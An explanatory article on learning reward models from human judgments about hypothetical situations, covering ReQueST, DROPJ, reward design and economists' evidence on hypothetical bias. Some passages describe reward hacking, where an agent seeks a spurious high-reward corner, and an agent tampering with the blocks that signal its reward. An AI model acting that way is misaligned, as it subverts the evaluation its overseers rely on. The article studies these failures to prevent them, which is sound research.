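# Human judgments about hypothetical and unfamiliar situations as preference data for AI

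## What a preference query about an unseen situation asks

Many AI systems learn what to do from human judgments. A developer shows people two chatbot replies, or two paths a robot arm might take across a kitchen, and records which one they prefer. The system learns from many such records to produce more of what people chose. This approach suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can define. Most drivers can recognize bad driving, for example, but few could write a numerical formula for it. The best-known form of the approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit chatbots to what their users want.

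A *preference query* asks a person to compare, rate or label outcomes or behaviours so that an AI system can learn what the person wants. The recorded answer is a *label*. Once in use, a system will encounter situations that no query covered, and in some of them a mistake would do serious harm. Developers can describe or simulate such situations in advance and ask people to judge them. A *hypothetical query* asks about a described or simulated situation that has no real consequences for the person answering. How much a developer can trust the answer depends on how the system uses it and on what would make it correct.

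### From answers to a reward model

Developers use labels to train a *reward model*, a learned function that scores outcomes or behaviours by how much it predicts people will want them. For comparisons the usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952 that ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

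P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the function to make people's choices as probable as possible. Developers can then have the system draft several replies and keep the one with the top score, or they can train the system to write replies that score high (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023, *Helping or Herding?*). Both methods use the reward model to score replies that no person has read.

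Ratings serve the same purpose. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), the user labels each step of an agent's behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral. In one task, where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a trap, these labels are worth 1, −10 and 0. A model predicts the probability of each label and averages the values, weighted by those probabilities. A step with a predicted probability of 0.5 of being good and 0.1 of being unsafe scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the agent would choose a neutral step, which scores 0, instead.

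A fitted function is a single best guess, and quite different functions may fit the labels about as well. A *reward posterior* keeps track of them: it is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to the possible reward functions after seeing the labels. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of a robot that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot scores a path by a weighted sum of the path's features, such as its distance from the laptop, its distance from the person and how upright the cup stays. It does not know the weights, so it applies Bayes' rule:

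P(weights | answers) ∝ P(answers | weights) × P(weights)

Each answer moves probability towards the weights under which a person would have been likely to give it. The learner then picks another query and repeats the update. Each update relies on an assumed model of how people respond. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes this explicit in its simulations by separating the true response model from the one the learner assumes, and the two may not match.

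The learner looks for the query with the largest *information gain*, the expected reduction in its uncertainty from asking. In the coffee example, the user has taught the robot to keep clear of the laptop but has paid little attention to how close it comes to the person, so the robot offers two paths that differ in their distance from the person. If the robot also tells the user to consider only the features it is unsure about, and the user does so, a pair of paths alike in those features yields no information. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that also redesigns the surroundings, so that the user has to make a choice that reveals their preferences.

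Calculating uncertainty exactly in this way works for models with a handful of weights. Neural networks have far too many parameters for exact calculation, so researchers have mostly relied on substitutes, according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). They train several networks on the same labels and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty, or they switch off random parts of one network and measure how much its output changes. Reddy and colleagues use the first method, with four networks.

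### What ordinary data leave open

Collecting more labels does not always narrow the posterior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well. Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one can add the same constant to the score of every reply to a given prompt without changing any predicted choice. A learner that only needs to find the best behaviour can stop once every remaining candidate recommends the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point in general form. The ambiguity causes trouble when the candidates agree on everything in the training data but disagree about something the system will meet later.

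Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem. A train is heading towards some people, and the conductor can divert it onto another track, where it may hit others. A consequentialist reward function favours whichever track leaves fewer people hurt. A deontological one penalises the conductor for steering the train into anybody. Suppose the training data contain only two sorts of case. In some, one track is empty, and both functions favour the empty track. In the rest, there are people on both tracks but fewer on the current one, and both functions favour leaving the train where it is. However many of these cases a person labels, and however carefully, the labels will fit both functions equally well. The functions disagree only when more people are on the current track and at least one is on the other.

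In an invented example, a learner starts with even odds on the two functions and assumes that people pick the option their own values favour nine times in ten. A label from a case where the functions agree is equally probable under both, so the odds stay even and the learner gains no information, however often it asks. One label from the case where they disagree moves the odds to nine to one. The expected gain from that query is about 0.53 bits, out of the one bit needed to tell two equally likely functions apart.

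The trolley case is an extreme instance of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for the method, notes that machine learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data, while a reward model has to be accurate on states the agent has never visited. In the paper's demonstration with Atari games, the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its score in the game fell sharply.

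Reward models can disagree even under a milder shift. For each of three language tasks and three model sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. The researchers then had each model choose the best of 16 replies from a language model. On the summarisation and dialogue tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose different replies more than half the time. The preference data had determined how the models scored replies like those in the data, but their scores for other kinds of reply depended on the random seed.

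So the queries worth asking tend to concern rare cases. The learner cannot wait for these to occur, especially when the event is a train bearing down on people, so it has to ask about them as hypotheticals. Much then depends on one label. If the person answers the decisive trolley case wrongly, the ten thousand ordinary labels cannot correct the mistake, because they fit both functions. Reddy and colleagues use the trolley only as an illustration and do not test how people handle such a question. In their experiments, a program that already had the right answers stood in for the user.

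### Repeatable answers and correct ones

"Reliable" has two senses here, and answers can easily be reliable in one sense but not the other. *Test-retest consistency* is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again. *Criterion validity* is how well an answer agrees with an outside standard, such as the choice the person makes when the situation is real.

Inconsistent answers limit validity. Someone who picks A over B with 75% probability each time will agree with her own earlier answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) and can match a fixed standard at most 75% of the time. Consistency doesn't guarantee validity, however. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable, and that each can apply their own reading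 very consistently.

Suppose a company wants an assistant for people who have just lost their jobs. It shows a rater 20 pairs of replies and asks which reply in each pair is more helpful. She takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and always picks the reply with more facts about unemployment benefits. A month later the company repeats the questions and she gives the same answers, so her test-retest consistency is 100%. The company then shows the pairs to people who have just lost their jobs, and in 14 of the 20 they choose the gentler, less factual reply. Her answers match theirs in six pairs, or 30%. Collecting more labels from her would only increase the confidence of the model trained on her answers in the wrong reward.

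A developer can measure the consistency of a person's answers at any time by asking the same question twice. Measuring validity requires a standard to compare the answers with, and that standard is missing when the situation has not yet arisen. There is also more than one possible standard, since a developer could compare an answer with what the person would choose if the situation were real, how she would feel in it, or what she would endorse after reflection.

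Choice is the easiest of these to observe, and psychologists have staged real versions of the trolley problem to do so. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, participants had to decide whether to give an electric shock to one mouse or let five other mice receive it, without knowing that the shock was fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, hypothetical answers did predict the behaviour of 438 participants, who could let two people receive a painful shock or shock a third person instead. The experiments used different victims and numbers, so neither refutes the other, but together they show that findings on whether hypothetical answers predict real choices are mixed even within one family of dilemmas.

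In the mouse experiment, people's hypothetical responses did not predict their behaviour but did predict affective and cognitive aspects of the real decision. The responses therefore carried some information about the experience of deciding, though this does not show that people foresaw how they would feel.

Many designers of AI systems want to learn what people would judge on reflection, whether or not they say so. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) defines its target as a "deliberative reward", which is the evaluation that the principal, the party on whose behalf the system learns, wants the human to apply after processing all the relevant information. Strictly, this is the principal's criterion, and the person answering might still reject it after long reflection. People can also reject their own choices on reflection. A participant might shock the mouse in a panic and disown the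 decision a week later. Her earlier hypothetical answer could then be wrong about what she did but right about what she stands by.

There may also be no definite preference for reflection to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* distinguishes several ways a person can lack a preference between two things. She may merely lack knowledge or not have thought about the question, and would reach only one answer once she did. She may be able to settle it in several different ways, with nothing determining in advance which she will choose. Or she may be unable to settle it because she has no common basis for comparing, say, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. Only in the first case is there a single answer that she would endorse after reflection and that a label could match.

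Much of the dispute over hypothetical queries is about what standard to judge the answers by. Economists who study hypothetical bias, the systematic difference between what people say they would choose or pay and what they do when the choice is real, judge answers against the real choice. Psychologists who study how well people predict their own reactions compare the predictions with the feelings people report after the event. Researchers who think people form a preference while answering doubt that there is always an existing preference for the answer to match.

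### Hypothetical and unfamiliar

Trolley dilemmas are both hypothetical and unfamiliar, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one property to the other. An *unfamiliar situation* is one of a kind that the person answering has never experienced. If an interviewer asks someone who buys coffee every morning what she would pay for a cup tomorrow, the question is hypothetical but the situation is familiar. The participants who decided about the mice believed that a real animal would suffer, so the choice was not hypothetical to them, but few of them can have faced anything like it before.

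*Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* (2012) is a meta-analysis of studies that ask people to state what they would choose or pay. Earlier meta-analyses used only the variables that economic theory suggested, and they found no consistent pattern in the bias. Adding task familiarity and contextual cues substantially improved the statistical models. Familiarity could only have helped if hypothetical questions differ in how familiar they are to the people answering them.

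A situation can be new to the learner but familiar to the person. Reddy and colleagues also tested their method on a car-racing game, in which the car seldom leaves the road during training unless the learner deliberately seeks out such cases. A human driver could label a simulated slide onto the grass as unsafe from experience. The decisive trolley case is new to both the learner and the person, so the label can only record what the person makes of a description. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in tasks such as running a public transit system or planning a long course of drug treatments, where the user may not be able to evaluate the agent's behaviour meaningfully at all.

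## The case for asking about hypothetical situations before deployment

An agent that learns only from its own experience has to have an accident before it can learn to avoid one. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car that must drive off a cliff to learn not to. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) fell off a ledge more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned to stay on. A developer can accept such failures in a video game, but not with a real car.

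Other events are too rare to wait for. Suppose a delivery robot meets a certain hazard once in 100,000 trips. A developer who wants a 95% chance of recording the hazard at least once would have to observe about 300,000 trips, and by then the robot may already have handled it badly.

A person can judge a simulation of a dangerous event in a minute or two, without putting anyone at risk. She can know that she doesn't want her car to drive off a cliff without having experienced it. Her answer may be less reliable than one about something she does every day, but without it the learner has to extrapolate from ordinary cases, which may fit several reward functions equally well. Asking before deployment also lets the developer find the reward model's mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

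### How ReQueST composes its questions

Reddy and colleagues based a method on this reasoning called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving. ReQueST generates trajectories that never took place, and the user labels them.

The method starts with a learned simulator. The researchers recorded an agent acting at random in the training environment, then used these unlabeled records to train a model that predicts how likely each starting state is and which state follows when the agent takes a given action. In the car-racing game, another network first compresses each picture from 12,288 numbers to 32, which the simulator uses in place of the picture. Collecting the records carries some risk, because an agent acting at random can run into danger. However, a developer can reuse the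 simulator for any number of later tasks, and could also build it from safe demonstrations or records of past failures.

Next, a program searches for trajectories worth asking about. Ideally it would choose the one whose labels would most improve the agent's performance after deployment. That calculation needs an average over every possible trajectory, and the developer doesn't know which environment the agent will end up in. Reddy and colleagues replaced it with four simpler targets, and in each round the program composes one trajectory for each:

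- Behaviour that the reward model is uncertain about, measured by how far each network's predicted label probabilities lie from the average of the four.
- Behaviour with a high predicted reward. If the model overrates something, it is likely to turn up here, and the user can mark it down.
- Behaviour with a low predicted reward. Ordinary data contain few disasters, so these queries supply examples of unsafe states and let the user check what the model treats as unsafe.
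- Behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far, whatever its predicted reward. This helps most at the beginning, when disagreement among the networks is a poor guide to what they have yet to learn.

The user labels each step, the networks train on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with what the model rates as good and as dangerous. The agent acts in the real environment only after this process ends. It uses the simulator to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, scores them with the reward model, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again.

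In the navigation task with the goal and the trap, the user first labelled a few demonstrations. These contained mostly neutral states, with some good ones in the goal region, up and to the right of the start. The model extrapolated that going further up and to the right would be better still, even past the goal. The first high-reward queries therefore landed in the far corner, where the user labelled them neutral. An agent that used the uncorrected model might have headed for that corner, which would have been *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high predicted reward without doing what anyone wanted. After a few more rounds, the high-reward queries clustered in the goal, the low-reward ones in the trap, and the uncertain ones along the edges of both.

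### Realistic questions and informative ones

If the program considered only these targets, it could choose trajectories that nobody could make sense of. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism. The program looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is the score on one of the four targets, p is the probability that the simulator assigns to the trajectory, and λ is a nonnegative number that the developer sets. Suppose one trajectory scores 2 on the target but is very improbable, with a log p of −30, and another scores only 0.5 but is fairly ordinary, with a log p of −5. If λ is 0.01, the improbable trajectory has the higher combined score, 1.7 to 0.45, but if λ is 0.1, it has the lower one, −1 to 0.

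When λ is zero, the search optimizes only the target and ignores realism. The states in a trajectory no longer have to follow from one another, so a car could be on the road in one frame and somewhere else in the next. The user may not understand such a query, and the agent may never encounter anything like it. The image tasks keep some realism because the search runs over compressed images, and its results tend to decode into something like the network's training images. At the other extreme, labeled λ = ∞, the simulator predicts every state after the first. The trajectory is then always feasible under the simulator, but the search may miss the unusual cases that hypothetical questions were meant to cover.

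The best setting of λ depended on the task. When Reddy and colleagues tested the method on classifying handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best. In the navigation task, λ had to be zero. Each query was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, although the agent could move only a hundredth of the map's width per step. The researchers had designed this task so that λ = 0 would succeed and λ = ∞ would fail. In the car-racing game, λ = ∞ worked best. The ordinary objective produced incomprehensible trajectories even at high values of λ, so the researchers had to add constraints, such as starting every query from a real recorded state.

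Machine learning researchers had run into incomprehensible queries long before. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes an experiment that Baum and Lang published in 1992. Their algorithm learned to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as a 4 and a 7, from one image of each and from human judgments about artificial blends of the two. In theory, people could label the blends one at a time until the algorithm found the point where the 4 turns into a 7. Baum and Lang expected people to make many errors that way, so they let their subjects scan the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability".

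The results were poor. Three standard algorithms that learned from additional real images did better, as did a rule that ignored the human answers and drew the boundary halfway between the two original images. Only a boundary drawn in a random direction through the midpoint did worse. Baum and Lang suggested that the question was beyond human competence.

Many researchers concluded that artificial queries are useless in practice. Bary objects that finding the boundary between two digits is an unintuitive task, that other questions would have suited people better, and that the algorithm made no use of further real examples. One remedy she discusses restricts queries to examples close to real ones, such as a sentence from the training data with one word changed. ReQueST's realism term is similar, but it penalizes queries more the less probable they are.

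Neither remedy helps with every kind of hard question. Baum and Lang's subjects could not tell where a 4 becomes a 7, and there may have been no right answer, since nobody had written the images in between. The decisive trolley case is easy to picture, and a good simulator could render it perfectly, but people find it hard because they are unsure what they want. Raising λ would not make the question easier, and if such cases are improbable, it would make the program less likely to ask about them.

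### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that asked only about behaviour in the training environment. In one, the agent followed the current reward model, and in the other it acted at random. During training on the navigation task, the agent started far from the trap and rarely reached it, but in the test it started close by. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%.

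Across the three tasks, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines. In the digit and navigation tasks, this advantage depended on distribution shift. When the researchers evaluated the reward models under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse, because real trajectories were better training data for those conditions. Hypothetical queries are therefore worth asking when the system will encounter situations that its training environment seldom produces, but they are not a general substitute for ordinary queries.

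The conditions favoured ReQueST in other ways. The researchers wrote the rules of movement in the navigation task by hand, so the simulator had nothing to learn there. In the digit task, the user's real examples covered only the digits 5 to 9 and the test covered only 0 to 4, but the simulator was trained on all ten.

Most importantly, programs stood in for the users. In the navigation and racing tasks they always answered correctly, and in the digit task a classifier returned a label for any image. The uncertain queries in the digit task were coherent but ambiguous digits, similar to the images that Baum and Lang's subjects had trouble labeling. The experiments show how much a learner can gain from hypothetical questions if the answers are right, but not how many mistakes people would make or how much worse people would do as λ falls, because strange images do not confuse a program.

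### A test with human contractors

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the programs with people. Their agent moved through a three-dimensional arena and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks signaled the agent's reward, so the agent could corrupt its own reward by bumping into a block, much as a more capable system might tamper with the mechanism that evaluates it.

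Twenty contractors each spent eight hours (160 person-hours in total) exploring the arena while trying to avoid the hazard, and the researchers trained the simulator on recordings of these sessions. The reward model needed only 10 person-hours. A contractor watched short clips from the simulator and drew a *reward sketch* for each, a curve whose height shows how well the agent is doing at each moment. The first 500 sketches were of clips with random actions, and the next 200 were of clips that the program had optimised for high or low predicted reward.

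In the version with the cliff edge, this procedure led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. All of its falls during training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The agent trained this way ate two of the three apples on average, while the agent from standard reinforcement learning ate all three, so the added safety reduced performance somewhat. In the version with the blocks, standard reinforcement learning barely learned the task because its agent tampered with the blocks instead.

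The researchers then removed every recording that contained an accident and repeated the whole procedure, including new sketches. The new agent was about as safe as before. It had learned from simulated scenes to avoid the edge, although neither it nor the people whose recordings trained the simulator had fallen. This is good evidence for asking in advance, but the method depends on the danger having visible warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues contrast the cliff with a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate states between a safe cup and a broken one.

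The researchers told the contractors what was dangerous and how bad it was. Contractors were to draw 0 when no apple was in view, 2.5 when one was far away, 5 when the agent was close to it and up to 10 when it was very close. As soon as the agent came too near the edge or a red block, they were to draw −10, even if an apple was nearby. The researchers had thus already made the main value judgement in the task, that avoiding the hazard matters more than eating. In the version with the blocks, a contractor could not have told from the clip alone that a red block was dangerous.

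The study therefore answers part of Baum and Lang's doubt by showing that people can recognise a specified hazard in an artificial scene well enough to train a useful reward model. It does not show whether people can decide what they value in a case that no instruction covers. Rahtz and colleagues note that the method assumes people can recognise unsafe states, and that future systems may find ways to tamper that people cannot recognise.

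Contractors were also supposed to draw 0 for clips too blurry to follow. Since 0 was also the score for a view without apples, the reward model received the same number in both cases. Apples in the simulator flickered in and out of existence, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The researchers suspected that these faults, more than careless sketching, caused most of the reward model's errors.

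### Better simulators and a smaller role for the search

Simulators have improved a good deal since then. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft inside a model trained largely on recorded video. It also notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states an agent visits after its behaviour has changed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about coverage and adds that evaluating what an agent has learned from imagined trajectories still requires real or held-out interaction. This weakness especially affects hypothetical queries because they concern events for which there are few recordings. For example, a person may correctly label a skid as harmless in the simulation when a real car would have rolled over.

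Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) present DROPJ, the closest recent successor to ReQueST, in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They object that ReQueST's search takes a lot of computation and keeps the user in a long loop of labelling and retraining. In DROPJ, the user plays the game inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, and the recordings, including any crashes, supply the hypothetical situations. The user then compares pairs of short segments from the recordings and says which one is better and why.

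The user's reason for preferring a segment changes what the reward model learns. If she prefers the first segment because the second is unsafe, the model trains towards a 100% probability that people prefer the first. If she prefers it for an ordinary reason, such as faster progress, the target might be 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 75% corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 in the total score, while a target of 100% keeps pushing the scores further apart. A single preference label could not show whether the second segment was unsafe or just less good.

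Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ with real users on the car-racing game and on a harder version with potholes and other cars. Generating queries from the users' recordings took significantly less computation than other methods and sometimes improved the agent's performance. Preferences worked substantially better than other kinds of feedback. Justifications could make the agent significantly safer in the respects that users had singled out, but sometimes reduced its performance or other aspects of its safety. A possible drawback is that users will only drive into situations that occur to them, while ReQueST searches for whatever the reward model has not yet learned. This may matter more in a task whose dangers nobody has thought of than in a racing game, where the hazards are obvious.

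### Looking for environments where the reward fails

ReQueST varies what the agent does, while *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) varies the environment, to help designers who write reward functions by hand. These designers usually check a reward function in a few environments, then revise it when they eventually come across one where it leads to bad behaviour. He and Dragan wanted designers to find these environments before the robot is in use.

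Their program treats the designer's function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that

P(function she writes | true reward, environments) ∝ exp(β × total true reward of the resulting behaviour)

where the total runs over the environments she has considered so far, and β expresses how good a designer she is. A function that produces good driving on an open road is therefore likely under any true reward that approves of that driving, including rewards that differ about traffic jams. The program then proposes the environment with the highest expected information gain, the designer looks at how the robot behaves there and revises her function, and the program updates its probabilities.

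He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane. Over four rounds, fourteen robotics experts wrote reward functions that weighed six features, such as progress and distance from other vehicles. The environments the program chose led to fewer violations of seven criteria, including collisions and leaving the road, than environments picked at random or by an obvious measure of difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other vehicles where one reward function made the car crash.

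The experts also gave poor ratings to behaviour that broke none of the seven criteria, such as narrowly missing another car. An automatic search for rule violations would not have caught these cases. However, the experts all came from the researchers' own institution, and the method works best when the environments available during development include everything the robot will meet later.

*CRED* combines this approach with comparisons between trajectories. The program draws several sets of weights from its reward posterior, works out how the agent would behave if each were correct, and asks the user to choose between pairs of these behaviours. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), reports experiments in a simple grid world and in navigation on street maps. The method needed fewer rounds of questions than previous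 methods, and the rewards it learned carried over better to new environments. Its main drawback is computing time, since it must train a new policy for every set of weights it considers.

### Questions that people have never considered

These studies asked people about driving, where they have plenty of experience, or gave them rules to apply. In *One-step hypothetical preferences* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that asking about issues people have never thought about is also valuable. He observes that few of a person's preferences are on her mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in writing an essay isn't thinking about her taste in music, though she could describe it if a friend asked. Armstrong defines a hypothetical as a short intervention, such as a question or an email, that would lead a person to consider a situation and judge it. The interventions have to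 be short so that an AI system has little opportunity to change the values it is supposed to learn.

A *one-step hypothetical* presents a person with a new problem. Armstrong's examples include unusual variants of the trolley problem and the question of whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a living tribe were discovered. He describes this as a tentative first step towards coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Armstrong's version extends a person's everyday judgements using only her actual reactions, whereas the full proposal requires guessing what a wiser version of her would think.

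Armstrong expects the answers to depend on phrasing and timing, and to contradict one another more than answers to ordinary questions do. He still thinks they contain a lot of information, because they are not entirely random and the pattern of contradictions is also relevant. It is plausible that they contain at least some. If a person's answer to a two-way question is right only 60% of the time, it still moves a learner from even odds to three to two, whereas cases where the reward functions agree can't change the odds between them.

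That calculation assumes the person already has a preference that the answer can get right or wrong. Avturchin, commenting on Armstrong's post, asked whether a novel question might instead force a choice that the person then sticks to for consistency. He said he might answer the Neanderthal question at random and later find reasons why the answer should be true. Armstrong replied that he expected a bit of both, but that later rationalisation was not really relevant, because he was not proposing to carry out all these interventions. The AI system would estimate how the person would respond to them. This deals with the objection for questions that nobody asks. But the system has to base its estimates on something, and if a developer collects real answers to novel questions for that purpose, people may well go on to defend the answers they gave.

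## The view that hypothetical choices are biased but correctable

Governments and companies often need to know the value of things that nobody can buy yet, or that nobody sells at all, so economists have decades of experience with hypothetical questions. Many of them assume that the person answering has a real preference and that her answer reports it with an error, which researchers can estimate and remove. In the simplest version,

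stated value = k × true value

The number k is the *calibration factor*. If people say they would pay $30 for something and then pay $20 when the offer is real, k is 1.5. Researchers measure k when they can observe both the stated amount and the actual payment, and divide the stated amount by k when that is all they have. If the same could be done for preference queries, developers could safely use biased labels whose bias they knew. The method works only if k is about the same where researchers measure it and where they apply it.

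### The Exxon Valdez and the NOAA panel

In March 1989 the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Some of the damage was easy to price. A fisherman's loss is the catch he missed multiplied by the market price, and a motel's loss is how far its revenue fell below a normal season's. But many Americans who never expected to visit Alaska also cared about the damage to its coast. Economists call the value people place on things they do not use *passive-use value*, and it can't be inferred from what people buy.

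*Contingent valuation* measures such values with a survey. The interviewer describes a programme that would prevent a similar accident and says the household would have to help pay for it. She may ask for the most the person would pay, offer a series of prices, or hold a mock referendum in which the person votes for or against the programme at a given cost. For damage that has already happened, the right measure in principle is the smallest compensation people would accept, but researchers ask about payment because they expect people to name unrealistically high sums for compensation.

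A survey for the state of Alaska put the passive-use loss from the spill at about $2.8 billion. Exxon sponsored a symposium whose papers were highly critical of contingent valuation. *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) describes the debate of those years as "highly charged". The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing damage from spills. NOAA appointed a panel, chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to decide whether the method was reliable enough to use.

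Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found several of the criticisms compelling. In one study, people were willing, on average, to pay as much to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Defenders of the method pointed out that the questionnaire had described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so the programmes may have sounded similar. Critics suspected that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which does not depend on the number of birds. If the critics are right, no calibration factor can recover the value people place on the birds, because the answers carry almost no information about it.

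The panel also looked at experiments that compared hypothetical and real payments. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would contribute to keeping water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and gave a similar group the chance to contribute on the spot. The error was mostly in how many people said yes, which was higher when the question was hypothetical, while the amounts offered and paid were similar. A reanalysis of a survey about strawberries found that people overstated how many they would buy by as much as 50%.

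Arrow and colleagues concluded that people tend to overstate what they will pay when the question is hypothetical, for private goods as well as public ones. But they rejected the claim that the answers contain no useful information, and judged that a careful survey could be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages. They recommended that the survey preferably use face-to-face interviews and a referendum question, remind people of other things they could do with the money, let them decline to vote, and ask why they voted as they did.

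The panel was more cautious about correcting the answers afterwards. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, say the panel recommended dividing hypothetical values by two, but the panel wrote in its conclusions that "No automatic or mechanical calibration of responses seems to be possible." It expected judges and juries to weigh each survey as they weigh other evidence.

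One of the panel's proposals resembles a preference query. Market researchers had found that surveys predict relative demand better than absolute demand, so the panel suggested that the government agree on values for a few reference oil spills. Interviewers could then ask people whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent Standard Spill A. But the panel objected to asking one person to value accidents of several sizes, because this would force the answers to rise with the damage without making them more realistic. Someone who sees 2,000 birds next to 200,000 will choose to save the larger number, but that choice does not show that she would pay more to do so.

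### How large is the error?

Several research teams have since pooled experiments that measured both a hypothetical and a real value. An early meta-analysis by List and Gallet (2001) covered both willingness to pay and willingness to accept compensation. The published version of the analysis by Murphy and colleagues (2005) included only willingness to pay, expressed in money, and only studies that used the same kind of question for both values. Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, reviewed the evidence because health economists use willingness-to-pay surveys to decide which services are worth their cost. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) also included studies that used different kinds of question for the two values. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt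 and Bijmolt, 2020) covered only private goods and services.

| Meta-analysis | Data | Mean ratio of hypothetical to real value | Other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies, 58 ratios | about 3 | |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 ratios | 2.60 | median 1.35 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers, 159 comparisons | 3.2 | pooled estimate 1.79 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 ratios | 2.11 | median 1.41 |
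| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 ratios | | pooled estimate 1.21 |

Much of the disagreement comes from a few very large ratios of hypothetical to real values. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ratios range from 0.76 to 25.08, and half are no higher than 1.35, but the large ones pull the mean up to 2.60. Two of List and Gallet's ratios, 28.20 and 25.79, came from a single study that obtained the hypothetical values with an open question and the real ones with an auction, so the difference in method may explain part of the gap. If the mean of the 58 ratios was 3, these two made up nearly a third of their sum. Schmidt and Bijmolt excluded an experiment in which people said they would pay $109 on average and actually paid $12.

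The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. Kanya and colleagues' figure of 3.2 is a simple average. Their estimate fell to 1.79, with a range of uncertainty from 1.56 to 2.04, when they used a random-effects model, which gives more weight to precise comparisons and allows the true ratio to differ between studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of large values. For example, the ordinary mean of the ratios 1 and 4 is 2.5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 2.

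The table's two medians, 1.35 and 1.41, are close, so the typical overstatement is probably well below the factor of two or three that economists often cite. But the spread around the median makes it hard to correct an individual answer. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, one ratio in ten is above 3.69 for private goods and above 4.02 for public goods. In 16 of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 comparisons, people understated what they would pay.

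If a person says she would pay $40 for something, we can't tell from her answer how much to correct it. Dividing by 1.35 gives about $30, dividing by the pooled estimate of 1.79 gives about $22, and dividing by 3.2 gives $12.50. The right factor may also depend on the amount. Murphy and colleagues found that people exaggerated larger sums more, and estimated a factor of about 1 for a stated $10, 1.5 for $21.50 and 2 for $32.50. If that pattern continues, a stated $40 would be worth less than $20. The simplest equation in the same paper gives about $14.

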